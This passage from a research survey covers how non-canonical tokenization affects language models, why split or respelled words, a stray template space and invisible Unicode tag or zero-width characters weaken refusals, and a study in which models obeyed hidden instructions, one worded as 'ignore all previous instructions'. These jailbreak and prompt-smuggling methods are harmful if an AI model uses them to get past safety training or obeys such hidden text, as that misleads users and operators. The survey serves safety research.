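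These percentages somewhat overstate how well the models read the text, because guessing also earns points on multiple-choice tests. When the text was split into single characters, OLMo's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions with four options, fell from 77.0% to 32.4%. OLMo therefore retained 42% of its score, but guessing alone would give a score of 25%. Qwen fell from 72.4% to 45.8% on Winograd, a two-option test of what a pronoun refers to, which is no better than chance. On most of the other benchmarks, Qwen lost fewer than ten points.

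### Tasks where unusual splits help

For some tasks, the canonical tokenization is a poor choice. Llama 3.1 groups digits in threes from the left, so 8492079913 becomes 849, 207, 991 and 3. Grouping from the right gives 8, 492, 079 and 913, as people write it with commas, so the tokens count billions, millions, thousands and ones. This change raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers from 36.5% to 70.2%.

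Zheng and colleagues also found that splitting text into single characters improved results on three tasks that depend on spelling or exact symbols. Accuracy rose from 66.5% to 73.5% for counting letters, from 49.7% to 57.4% for inventing words to fit an acronym, and from 68.6% to 82.9% for choosing the right description of a piece of code. They designed these tasks to favour the alternative splits, so the results don't carry over to arithmetic or code in general.

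Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, tried random splits on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. OLMo 2 7B solved a few problems only with an unusual split of the prompt, but it solved more overall by answering the canonical prompt repeatedly with some randomness in the output.

### Distance from the canonical tokenization

Some splits change one word and others change all of them, so researchers need a measure of how unusual a tokenization is. *Adversarial Tokenization* (2025) uses an edit distance between token sequences. As Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, define it, inserting a token costs 1 and deleting one costs nothing. The distance from the canonical sequence v to another sequence u is therefore

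d(v, u) = |u| − ℓ(v, u),

where |u| is the number of tokens in u and ℓ(v, u) is the largest number of tokens that the two sequences share in the same order. If "revolution" is a single canonical token, then re + v + ol + ution is at distance 4 and the ten separate letters are at distance 10.

*Adversarial Tokenization* tested models of one to seven billion parameters on 15 four-choice questions at three levels of difficulty. For each distance from the canonical tokenization, it sampled 128 tokenizations of each question and measured how often the model gave the correct answer the highest probability. Accuracy fell smoothly as the distance grew. Fifteen questions is a small sample, but Zheng and colleagues found the same trend on a much larger set, where scores fell as tokenizations used more tokens relative to the canonical one.

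A smooth average can hide large differences between individual splits. For three of the HumanEval problems that Jain and colleagues examined more closely, only one of 256 random splits led to a working program.

The set-up also affects the size of the loss. Steger and colleagues put ten solved examples in canonical form before each question, then split the question with three cuts for every canonical token. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model lost only 1.2 to 5.2 percentage points on six general multiple-choice tests, but it lost 11.5 on a game about the letters inside words.

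### How models put words back together

A model trained only on canonical tokens can still benefit from learning spelling. For example, GPT-2's tokenizer encodes "dictionary" as one token but "dictionaries" as "diction" and "aries". Zheng and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a model has to learn something about letters to connect such words.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, looked for the original words inside three models that received single characters. At each layer, they compared the network's vector at every character position with the input embeddings of the whole vocabulary and kept the five best matches. Their recovery score is

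R = |T ∩ P| / |T|,

where T is the set of canonical tokens in the text and P is the set of all matches at that layer. At the best layer, R was about 96% for Gemma 2 9B, 51–55% for Qwen2.5 7B and 56–71% for Llama 3.2 3B, although none of these tokens had been in the input.

Finding a word in the vectors doesn't prove that the model uses it, so Yang and colleagues also removed it. They took the direction w that corresponds to a canonical token and subtracted that component from the vectors h at the token's characters:

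h ← h − (h · w)w

Accuracy dropped sharply when this intervention started in the early layers but hardly changed when it started in later ones. Blocking attention between the characters of a word in the first five layers also lowered the recovery score. The models therefore seem to assemble words early and then process them much as they would canonical tokens.

This account is incomplete because the recovery score doesn't explain the differences between model families. Llama 3.2 3B recovered more words than Qwen2.5 7B, but it lost 35.8 points on ARC-Easy, an easier set of science questions, compared with 2.3 for Qwen.

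### When the ability appears in training

Zheng and colleagues took OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 at each stage of training and gave them prompts split into characters. The base models produced text like "I aam glade tio hear", and at most 32% of their words were common English words. Most of the improvement came with supervised fine-tuning.

To find out which part of this stage matters, they fine-tuned a small Llama base model in several ways. With the normal procedure, 79% of the words in the model's answers were common English words. This fell to 7% without markers between request and response, and to 18% with markers but no real requests. A simple template with the words "Question" and "Answer" worked well, so the model needs to learn that the request and the response are separate texts, but the exact markers are unimportant.

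Llama 3.1 8B could read much of the unusually tokenized input even before instruction tuning. When Zheng and colleagues prompted it to repeat a word split into characters, the base version succeeded 90.8% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 92.0%. Both did little better than chance at telling a correctly spelled but oddly split word from a real misspelling, probably because they treat unusual splits as typing errors. The base model continues in the same style, while the tuned model has learned to answer fluently however the request is written.

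Jain and colleagues found further evidence that models begin to understand unusual tokenizations during pretraining. They measured how well OLMo 2 7B predicted a passage of Wikipedia text when it had first been given a copy of the passage with every eligible token split at random. In the final model, the copy lowered the average surprisal (the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct token) from about 2.5 to 0.06 per token. Tests on earlier versions of the model showed that this benefit grew throughout pretraining.

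A model can understand input in a form that its fine-tuning never covered. The fine-tuning requests were tokenized canonically, but the model also gave useful answers to requests split in other ways. Other behaviors learned in fine-tuning may not extend as far. For example, a model may understand a request split in an unusual way but refuse it less reliably than it would in canonical form.

### Differences between languages

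Most of these results come from English, which has a large share of the vocabulary in nearly all tokenizers. In July 2026, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, extended the tests to 27 languages and six tasks. They define the ideal as tokenization invariance. If T(x) is the set of all token sequences that decode to the string x, a model f is invariant when

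f(t₁) ≈ f(t₂) for any t₁ and t₂ in T(x).

Here f can be the model's answers, its output probabilities or its internal vectors. Ghosh and Jyothi mainly compared scores, which is a lenient test because different sets of answers can have the same score. The table shows the average loss relative to the canonical score.

| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
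| Qwen3 8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Llama's losses are about twice as large as in Zheng and colleagues' English tests, although the benchmarks differ. They also tested Qwen2.5 7B in Chinese and found a loss of only two to four points, so performance outside English isn't always poor.

Longer input is only part of the reason, because different token boundaries can cause errors even when the number of tokens is nearly the same. In one test, Ghosh and Jyothi used only non-canonical tokenizations that were at most 5% longer than the canonical one. On translated ARC questions, accuracy fell from 78.9% to 71.1% in Hungarian and from 45.6% to 41.1% in Basque, but barely changed in English, from 88.0% to 87.9%.

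Ghosh and Jyothi connect the differences to fragmentation, the average number of tokens per word in canonical text. In English, models were more likely to get a question wrong after a random split if its words were more fragmented. This relationship was much weaker in Italian and Basque, and the study didn't separate the effect of fragmentation from that of the amount of training data in each language.

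Very high fragmentation can also make a model look robust. Qwen3's tokenizer already splits Gujarati almost into characters, so an average test sentence has only about 10 possible tokenizations, compared with roughly 10⁶⁰ in Gemma 3. Qwen3's scores in Gujarati hardly change because there is little left to split. Ghosh and Jyothi excluded Gujarati and eight similar languages from their main results for this reason.

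### Which models researchers have tested

The experiments that change only the tokens cover models of roughly 1 to 27 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Gemma 2, Gemma 3, OLMo 2 and Mistral families, all from 2025 or earlier. Within a family, larger models usually cope better. Yang and colleagues measured this on ARC-Easy:

| Model | Canonical | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
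| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 89.6% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 92.3% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.6% | 93.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 87.0% | 53.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.8% | 93.3% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 83.5% | 25.1% |

Mistral's drop to chance level shows that size alone isn't enough for a model to read unusual tokenizations well. Ghosh and Jyothi found smaller gains from size in Qwen3, whose average loss on multilingual mathematics fell from 21.1% with 4 billion parameters to 16.2% with 14 billion.

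Two related studies altered the text itself, so their results are only indirect evidence. *TokSuite* (2025) compared three Llama-style models with 300 million to 7 billion parameters on inputs with noise and other changes, and found that robustness hardly improved with size. *TokDrift* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) tested models with up to 70 billion parameters on program code with added spaces or renamed variables, which don't change what the code does. For the best model, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, the edits changed whether the answer was correct in 6.09% of the affected cases.

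The GlitchPatch results show that replacing a single bad token with smaller pieces often helps newer open models such as Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4, but they don't show how these models handle a whole prompt split into unusual pieces. None of these experiments included the strongest commercial models. Their providers generally accept text and tokenize it themselves, so outside researchers can't choose the splits.

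## Why refusals weaken when words are split differently

Several studies report that open models refuse harmful requests less reliably when the same or nearly the same words are split into unusual tokens. *Adversarial Tokenization* kept the text the same and gave the models non-canonical tokenizations of it, which isolates the effect of the tokens. Other studies changed the spelling slightly, so that the tokenizer itself split familiar words into pieces. This is closer to ordinary use, since anyone can type a misspelled word, but it changes the text along with the tokens.

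### Broad pretraining and narrow refusal training

A model can understand an unusually tokenized harmful request well enough to answer it, yet fail to recognize that it should refuse. *Adversarial Tokenization* attributes this to the very different amounts of training behind understanding and refusal. Pretraining adjusts the whole network on an enormous quantity of text, and in the process the model learns a word's meaning under many of its possible tokenizations. Safety training comes later, uses comparatively little data, and moves probability from harmful answers to refusals mainly for canonical token sequences.

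Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck add in their conference poster *Adversarial [Token,iza,tion]* that pretraining text is multilingual and full of typos and strange spacing, while post-training data is heavily curated. A typo usually makes the tokenizer split a word in an unusual place, so pretraining gives a model some practice at reading words split this way.

The word-recovery experiments of Yang and colleagues support the claim about understanding. Busigin and Pinter (2026) found in *Inside the LLM Word Factory* that Llama 2 7B assembles English words in layer 1. Attention carries a signal from the earlier pieces of a word to its last piece, and the feed-forward part of the layer combines that signal with the last piece's embedding.

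Zheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on canonically tokenized requests also teaches it to answer oddly split ones. Models learn both to answer and to refuse from canonical examples, so the absence of unusual splits in training can't by itself explain why refusals weaken more. The difference may come from the amount and variety of data, because instruction data covers all kinds of tasks and refusal data covers only a narrow set of requests. A direct test would vary the amount of refusal data and keep the rest of the training fixed.

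### What the safety data contains

Li, Liu and Wu (2026), in *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, tested the explanation on five open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Qwen2.5, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral families. They first searched three public alignment datasets for prompts with deliberately broken-up words and found none among 30,000 examples. To check the search, they also ran it on prompts they knew to be fragmented, and it found at least 99% of them at the relevant strengths.

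A simple calculation shows how much a count of zero can rule out. If a share p of all such data were fragmented, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 30,000 would be

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰⁰,

which falls to 5% when p is about 0.0001. The true share is therefore probably below one in 10,000. This applies only to public datasets like these three, and companies may use other data that they do not publish. The search also concerned deliberate fragmentation, so the datasets may well contain ordinary typing errors.

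Missing data is only circumstantial evidence, so Li and colleagues also altered selected words in the prompts. The disruption came from altering the safety-related words, which mark a request as dangerous. This counts against the idea that all damage to a prompt weakens refusals equally.

Their main measurement was whether the first token of the answer still pointed towards a refusal. This is an imperfect measure of harm, because a model can drop its usual refusal opening and still write something harmless or useless. Only 48% of the answers that lost the refusal opening were harmful, ranging from 29% to 65% across the models.

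### Where the refusal signal disappears

Li and colleagues used activation patching to find where in the network the signal is lost. This method copies internal states from one run of a model to another. The researcher runs the model on the normal request and stores its vectors at every layer, then runs it on the fragmented version. At one layer of the second run, the researcher replaces the vectors with the stored ones, and the remaining layers continue from there. If the refusal returns, the copied vectors contained something that the fragmented version lacked. Repeating this at different layers shows where the differences between the two runs affect refusal.

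The map pointed to roughly the last 30% of the layers, or about the last ten in a network of 32. Busigin and Pinter found that networks combine tokens into words at the very beginning, so the two results are consistent with the model reading the request correctly and failing later, when it selects a response. However, patching tends to favour late layers. At the extreme, copying the final vector reproduces the next token of the original run.

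Aswal and Jaiswal (2025), in *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs*, reached a similar conclusion by other methods. They studied spellings that imitate pronunciation, such as "dezain" for "design", in the mixture of Hindi and English that many people use in text messages. They first estimated how much each input token contributed to a safe response in Llama 3 8B. Sensitive words in their normal spelling contributed strongly up to the middle layers, but the pieces of respelled words contributed little. This part of the evidence is limited because they selected prompts on which respelling already had a strong effect. In the example they show, they also replaced an English word with a Hindi one, so the language changed as well as the tokens.

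Aswal and Jaiswal then trained a probe at each layer to separate harmful from harmless prompts in normal English. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a network's internal vectors as input. They tested the probes on respelled prompts without further training.

| Layer of Llama 3 8B | Accuracy on normal English | Accuracy on respelled prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | about 99% | about 50% |
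| 7–17 | about 99% | up to about 99% |
| 24–32 | about 99% | about 50% |

An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing, so the network represents the two spellings in much the same way in the middle layers. After layer 17, the representations become less similar.

Despite the drop, the late layers may still encode the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts, but along a different direction, which a probe trained on respelled prompts might find. The probes may also have learned to detect topic in addition to harm, because the harmless prompts came from a general collection of instructions.

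Late differences also occur with requests that have nothing to do with safety. Jain and colleagues gave OLMo 2 7B programming problems in canonical form and in S random splits, and compared the vectors h at the last token of the prompt. For each layer they computed the length of the average displacement,

‖(1/S) Σ (h_split − h_canonical)‖, where the sum runs over the splits.

During pretraining, this length shrank in the early and middle layers but grew in the last one, and prompts with typos showed the same pattern. In their count, only a normalization step separates the last layer from the one before it, so part of the growth may reflect a change in scale. Even so, sensitivity near the output appears to be a general property of the network. The refusal signal is lost in the late layers, which is consistent with narrow safety training but also with a broader weakness.

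### Training on fragmented prompts

If missing data is the cause, the obvious fix is to add it. Li and colleagues trained 55 versions of their models as part of a grid of 68 conditions, then measured whether they refused fragmented harmful requests.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses, did not reliably fix the problem. In the three of the five families where the researchers could rule out the number of training examples as a confounder, no DPO configuration closed the gap consistently across random seeds and pools of training examples, so a single successful run would have been misleading.

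Supervised fine-tuning on fragmented prompts closed the gap in three of the five families, but only because it made the models refuse more often in general, including when requests were harmless. Li and colleagues conclude that fragmented training data is necessary but not sufficient for a repair.

This conclusion depends on the training method. They used LoRA, which leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and learns a small correction to it:

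W′ = W + BA

Here B and A are thin matrices, so their product can change W in only 16 directions. Training all the weights, or including fragmented text from the start of post-training, might give a different result. The percentages also depend on who judges the answers. The three judges ranked the conditions in a stable order, but the absolute rates were uncertain by about 18 percentage points in either direction.

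### Telling repair from blanket refusal

A model could pass every test that uses fragmented harmful requests by learning to refuse anything with broken-up words, without learning anything about harm. It would then also refuse harmless requests from people who type badly. To detect this, researchers need to split harmless requests in the same way and compare the refusal rates for both sets.

| Effect of training | Fragmented harmful request | Fragmented harmless request |
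|---|---|---|
| No repair | Often answered | Answered |
| Blanket refusal | Refused | Refused |
| Selective repair | Refused | Answered |

Li and colleagues propose Conv-Benign, a test that pairs harmful requests with harmless ones, as a candidate for wider use. Without the harmless requests, a model that refuses everything would look the same as one repaired to refuse only harmful requests.

The problem is common in safety training. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, trained two Llama 3 models on the prompts they handled worst. The rate of successful attacks fell from 11.5% and 20.1% to between 1% and 3%, but the refusal rate for harmless prompts that resembled attacks rose from 14–22% to 74–94%. Testing only on harmful prompts would have missed this increase.

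Aswal and Jaiswal tried a repair that needs no examples of refusals. They froze Llama 3 8B up to layer 17 and trained the later layers to treat a respelled prompt like its normal English version. The loss has one term for the internal vectors h and one for the output probabilities p:

L = average of [1 − cos(h_English, h_respelled)] + 4 · KL(p_English ‖ p_respelled)

The average runs over the trained layers. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The model's own response to the English version serves as the teacher. After training, the English probes reached 90–99% accuracy on respelled prompts in the late layers, and the share of harmful answers to 521 respelled requests fell from 46% to 22%.

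In principle, matching outputs could avoid blanket refusal, because a harmless respelled request would inherit the helpful answer to its English version. Aswal and Jaiswal report that 91% of the answers were still relevant after training, compared with 94% before. Their relevance score leaves out refusals, however:

relevance = relevant answers / (relevant answers + irrelevant answers)

A model could keep the same score while refusing most harmless requests, so this figure cannot replace a paired test. The experiment does show that changing only the later layers can recover part of the lost behaviour, but it doesn't rule out repairs elsewhere.

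Safety data that matches the problem has worked better for writing style. Xiao et al. (2026), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, found that fine-tuning a model on text in a particular style makes it more vulnerable to harmful requests in that style. Across three models, adding a small amount of safety data in the same styles preserved refusals better than the other methods they compared. Changing the style generally leaves words whole, which may make it easier to link the new examples to what the model has already learned about harmful requests.

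### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Another explanation concerns the model's answer rather than the request. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens a model writes. Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The researchers then started the answers of the base model, which had no safety training, with one of several refusal phrases. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. A change in the opening words can therefore produce most of the visible effect of safety training.

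They measured this change with the KL divergence between the safety-trained model and the base model at each position k of a harmful answer:

D(k) = Σ p_trained(v) · log[p_trained(v) / p_base(v)], where the sum runs over every vocabulary entry v.

The probabilities at position k depend on the request and the answer up to that point. D(k) was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data, which rarely includes answers that start out harmful and then turn into refusals. When Qi and colleagues added such examples, the models became more robust to several common attacks.

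*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still treats it as established that safety training is concentrated in the first few tokens. Its method keeps the intervention near the start of the response but has the model assess the request and record an explicit decision before answering.

Shallow refusals help to explain why a small change in the input can have a large effect. If much of a refusal depends on its opening, an unusual input only has to make that opening less likely. This doesn't explain why splitting a safety-related word makes the opening less likely, so the explanation based on narrow training data is still needed. The two explanations are compatible, and the first-token measurements of Li and colleagues fit both.

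### A stray space

Refusals can also fail when every word of the request is intact. In *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, Lin, Brown and colleagues (2025) found that adding a space to the end of a chat template, just before the model's answer, made many open models refuse less often. They had first added the space by accident while working on a different experiment. The space becomes a separate token, as it did when Vieira and colleagues added one to GPT-2's proverb.

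To find the cause, Lin and colleagues tokenized 10,000 samples of web text with six tokenizers and recorded which token followed each lone space. Tokenizers normally attach a space to the word after it, and in five of the six, at least 96% of lone spaces came before a number. They therefore suspected that a lone space prompts models to begin a numbered list. With an added space, Guanaco, Mistral and Vicuna began 98%, 97% and 82% of their answers with a number, while none of the models they examined did so without it.

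Llama 2 was unaffected, although Guanaco and Vicuna use the same tokenizer. Llama 2 normally begins its answers with a space, which suggests that fine-tuning had trained it to continue after one. Lin and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning two copies of Vicuna 7B on the same 1,000 instructions, putting an extra space before each sample for one copy. When they added the space to the template, the copy trained without the extra space gave harmful answers to 99% of the test requests, compared with 23% for the copy trained with it. They counted any answer without typical refusal phrases as harmful, a rule that agreed with their own reading in 74 of 80 cases. The copy trained with the extra space was still vulnerable to some punctuation marks.

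The lone space weakens refusals through a different mechanism from a split safety word. It is a rare token, but in web text a number usually follows it, and this association appears to compete with the refusal. In both cases, safety training had not covered the token sequence. Here too, ability suffered much less than refusal, since Mistral's accuracy on school mathematics dropped only slightly.

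*Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that models still refuse after most small random changes to their input embeddings, and describes a broad region around a harmful request in which refusal is stable. Replacing one token with several others is a larger and less random change, which may be why it can have more effect.

### Misunderstanding that looks like safety

*Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, October 2026) provides the strongest evidence against a general weakness. Maddula rewrote 300 harmful requests in six ways and gave all the versions to five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. An automated judge sorted the 10,500 answers into harmful, safe, misunderstood and unclear. The table leaves out the unclear answers and the sixth form, which combined several changes.

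| Form of the request | Harmful | Safe | Misunderstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 22.9% | 76.9% | 0.3% |
| Added emojis | 20.3% | 79.6% | 0.1% |
| Invisible characters | 17.2% | 82.1% | 0.7% |
| Look-alike letters | 16.9% | 76.3% | 6.3% |
| Digits in place of letters | 2.4% | 60.4% | 36.5% |
| Encoded text | 0.1% | 32.9% | 65.6% |

None of the changes made harmful answers more common overall. In the last two rows they nearly disappeared, but mostly because the models no longer understood the request. Of the 343 plain requests that had produced harmful answers, the models misunderstood 299 when they were encoded and gave a safe response to only 34. Counting only harmful answers would have made this look like an improvement in safety.

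The averages hide large differences between models. Mistral 7B gave 85% of the harmful answers and complied with 91% of the plain requests, which left little room for an increase. Maddula also applied fixed rules to every request, while Li and colleagues chose changes for their effect on refusals. Odd spelling that isn't chosen for that effect may therefore weaken refusals little on average, even if certain splits weaken them a lot. Maddula's study had no harmless control prompts, so it can't show whether the models had trouble with altered text in general or only with harmful requests in that form.

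### Services that accept only text

Users can't choose the token IDs when a service accepts only strings, which *Adversarial Tokenization* lists as a limit on its results for closed models. Re-encoding the input also largely removes that choice. Neither restriction keeps misspelled words whole, because their canonical tokenization is already a series of fragments.

Aswal and Jaiswal found that respelling requests also weakened refusals in two commercial models, GPT-4o mini and an image generator based on Gemini 3 Pro. They could send these models only ordinary text and could not look inside them, so the analysis of layers applies only to Llama. Lin and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 through interfaces that let a developer begin the model's answer. The space did not weaken refusals in either model, though some other characters did.

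The evidence for the frontier models of 2026 is indirect. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026) concludes that their refusals still depend too much on the surface form of a request, but it varied literary style, not tokenization. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) measured fragmentation using the tokenizers of several open models, including Qwen3.5 9B. Keyboard errors fragmented the text two to three times as much as filler words added at the same rate, and they reduced accuracy more. However, a model's accuracy on misspelled questions is a poor guide to whether it will refuse a misspelled harmful request.

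## Characters that people cannot see and models can read

Unicode has characters that normally display nothing on a screen, so two texts can look identical even though one contains hundreds of extra code points. The tokenizer turns those code points into tokens like any others, and several recent models can read whole sentences written in them.

### What invisible characters are for

Most invisible characters have ordinary uses. Zero-width joiners and non-joiners control how neighbouring characters connect. In Devanagari, the script of Hindi, two consonants often fuse into one shape. A zero-width joiner between them signals the font to use a half form of the first consonant instead, and a zero-width non-joiner keeps the two letters apart. Persian writers use the non-joiner inside words whose parts should not connect. The joiner also combines emojis, so a woman, a joiner and a laptop appear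 as a single picture of a woman at a computer.

Variation selectors set the shape of the character before them. One turns a plain heart symbol into the red emoji, and others select a particular form of a Chinese character, which can matter in writing Japanese names.

Invisible direction marks help software display text that mixes left-to-right and right-to-left scripts. Hebrew and Arabic run right to left, but an English name inside a Hebrew sentence runs left to right, and software can put the punctuation next to the name on the wrong side. A direction mark sets which direction applies to the punctuation.

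The Tags block is a range of 128 code points, 97 of them in use, that mirrors the basic English letters, digits and punctuation. Unicode created it to label the language of a text, later withdrew that use and then gave the characters a new role in flag emojis. Amazon's cloud division explains the system in AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling*. Most national flags consist of two special letters, such as U and S. The flag of England is a black flag followed by tag letters for the region code "gbeng" and a closing tag:

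| Code point | Name | Bytes in UTF-8 |
|---|---|---|
| U+1F3F4 | Waving black flag | F0 9F 8F B4 |
| U+E0067 | Tag letter g | F3 A0 81 A7 |
| U+E0062 | Tag letter b | F3 A0 81 A2 |
| U+E0065 | Tag letter e | F3 A0 81 A5 |
| U+E006E | Tag letter n | F3 A0 81 AE |
| U+E0067 | Tag letter g | F3 A0 81 A7 |
| U+E007F | Cancel tag | F3 A0 81 BF |

According to *Ascii Smuggling*, part of the documentation for the vulnerability scanner garak, the Unicode specification requires tag characters to follow an emoji. A sentence written in tag characters without a preceding emoji therefore has no proper use.

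### Why the screen is blank but the token sequence is not

Software usually draws an empty box when a font lacks a picture for a character, but Unicode makes an exception for tag characters. Embrace The Red's *ASCII Smuggler Tool*, a post on a security blog by Johann Rehberger, quotes the rule that software that doesn't support tags "will display any sequence of tag characters as invisible". The flag of England is encoded as a black flag followed by six tag characters, so an old phone that doesn't support it shows only the black flag.

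Not all software hides tag characters. In the comments on Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* (2024), a reader reported opening a file of them in Chrome and seeing groups of visible characters, roughly one for each hidden letter. The linguist Mark Liberman replied that the official treatment is to display nothing.

A byte-level tokenizer doesn't skip invisible characters, because it works from bytes and doesn't use fonts. The seven code points of England's flag take 28 bytes and therefore at most 28 tokens. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (Li, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) tested 130 invisible characters with ten tokenizers. Only the small T5 model's tokenizer ignored any of them, and it ignored six. In GPT-4o's tokenizer, 11 of the characters added one token each, 13 added two, 42 added three and 64 added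 four. Emojis were about as likely as invisible characters to add exactly one token, so the tokenizers don't treat invisible characters as a special case.

A model also has to learn what these tokens mean. Embrace The Red suggested in January 2024 that the training data had contained tag characters. A model might learn a lot from a few examples because, as the table shows, all the tag letters in the flag begin with the same three bytes, and the fourth changes in step with the ordinary alphabet. A model that sees such flags next to the names of places could pick up the pattern and extend it to other letters. No experiment has yet traced the ability to particular training data.

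### How many characters draw nothing

Li and colleagues started with the 235 code points in Unicode's "Control" and "Format" categories, where invisible characters are most likely to be found. They displayed each one in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file, and removed every character that was visible or changed the layout, such as the right-to-left override, which reverses the order of the text after it. This left 130 characters that were invisible in all three settings.

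The count of 130 depends on the settings and categories chosen. Li and colleagues caution that some of these characters may become visible in other programs. The study didn't test Unicode's 256 variation selectors because they belong to a different category.

They then checked where the characters survive:

| Route | Surviving characters, out of 130 |
|---|---|
| Copying from Reddit, LinkedIn, Wikipedia or GitHub | 130 |
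| Extracting text from a PDF with a program | 20 |
| Copying from a PDF in Firefox | 0 |
| Cleaning training data as for the Pile | 123 |
| Cleaning training data as for C4, CCNet, RedPajama, Dolma or FineWeb | 130 |
| Pasting into DeepSeek or Le Chat | 130 |
| Pasting into ChatGPT | 32 |

The PDF result depends on the font, and with Helvetica only two characters survived. The page source of Reddit and LinkedIn contained many of the characters as visible escape codes, which a program can convert back into the original characters. The six cleaning procedures are reconstructions from public code and papers, and companies may clean their data differently. Some of the procedures also give text with invisible characters a lower quality score, which can keep the whole document out of the training set.

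### Marking documents to detect training

Li and colleagues used 121 of these characters to help authors find out whether someone has fine-tuned a model on their work. Before publishing, the author inserts a mark of 32 invisible characters, in eight groups of four, without changing the visible wording. The first five groups are the cue and the last three are the reply. The author puts the first four groups of the cue in some passages, and the fifth group together with the reply in others, so that the model can learn to connect the cue with the reply. To audit a model, the author sends it text containing the whole cue and checks whether the reply appears in the output.

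A ranking test guards against coincidence. The author receives K marks, uses one at random and keeps the others unused. If the model never saw the documents, the used mark is no more likely than the rest to score highest. Claiming a match only when it ranks among the top k therefore limits the false positive rate:

FPR ≤ k/K

With 99 unused marks and k = 1, the limit is 1%.

In the main test, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B were fine-tuned on sets of 1,000 blog posts, poems or news articles, in which 40 or 60 documents carried a mark. The audit detected 29 of 30 marks. In more than 100,000 attempts, no model produced the reply assigned to an unused mark.

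If one prompt produces the reply with probability p, X independent prompts all fail with probability (1 − p)ˣ. For Mistral with 40 marked blog posts, p was 0.28, so 40 prompts would all fail with probability 0.72⁴⁰, or about two in a million. This formula is too optimistic. The single missed mark belonged to Mistral's news articles, where the formula put the chance of failure at about 10⁻²⁵. Some marks evidently fail on every prompt, so the prompts are not independent.

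The method also works only if nobody removes the marks. The invisible characters are easy to delete, and paraphrasing the text or translating it into another language and back destroyed every mark. The experiments covered only fine-tuning with small added matrices, as in LoRA, and the signal may be weaker after pretraining. Even so, a few dozen documents were enough to teach the models sequences that no human reader would notice.

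### The Reverse CAPTCHA experiment

*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, March 2026) tested whether models follow instructions written in invisible text. The test reverses the roles in a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that people can solve and programs can't.

Graves wrote 30 trivia questions and added to each an invisible instruction to reply with a different, wrong word. One version used tag characters, with one for each hidden letter. The other wrote each letter as a pattern of eight zero-width characters. There were four levels of help:

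- no mention of hidden text
- a system prompt that named the code points and stated that they contained an instruction
- a system prompt that also explained how to decode them
- the same explanation, with the hidden instruction reworded as an attack that told the model to ignore all previous instructions

Combining two encodings with four levels gives eight conditions, and a control without hidden text makes nine, with 270 cases in all. Graves gave the cases to five models, with and without a tool for running Python code, and repeated each condition at least three times, producing 8,308 outputs. An output counted as compliance if it contained only the hidden answer, so a reply with both answers did not count.

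| Model | Compliance without tools | Compliance with tools | Cohen's h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% | 1.37 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% | 1.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% | 1.16 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% | 0.87 |

Cohen's h measures the difference between two proportions:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

By convention, 0.8 is already a large effect. Four of the five models exceeded it when they got the tool.

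The tool makes such a difference because it lets the model decode the hidden sentence with a short program. The program reads the code points as numbers, converts them to letters and prints the result for the model to read as ordinary text. Graves found such programs in the typical compliant answers. Without the tool, the model has to recover each letter from unfamiliar tokens within its own network.

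The more effective encoding differed between models. With the tool and a hint, GPT-5.2 complied in 69–70% of the zero-width cases but almost never in the tag cases. Claude Opus 4 complied in every tag case and in 48–68% of the zero-width cases. Graves suspects that differences in the tokenizers or the training data explain this, but did not test it.

The attack wording lowered compliance from 32.0% to 23.9% in Claude Opus 4 and from 11.8% to 6.1% in GPT-5.2, and raised it from 43.7% to 59.6% in Claude Sonnet 4. The attack wording always came with full decoding rules, while the averages for the neutral wording appear to include cases with little or no decoding help. The decreases are therefore probably understated, and Sonnet's increase may come from the extra help rather than the wording.

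### Decoding when told to and obeying unprompted

The averages in the table combine all levels of hints, which affected compliance as much as tools did. Without hints or tools, no model complied in more than 1.1% of cases. With tools alone, compliance ranged from 0% to 11%. It reached 98–100% only when the most susceptible models had both tools and a hint.

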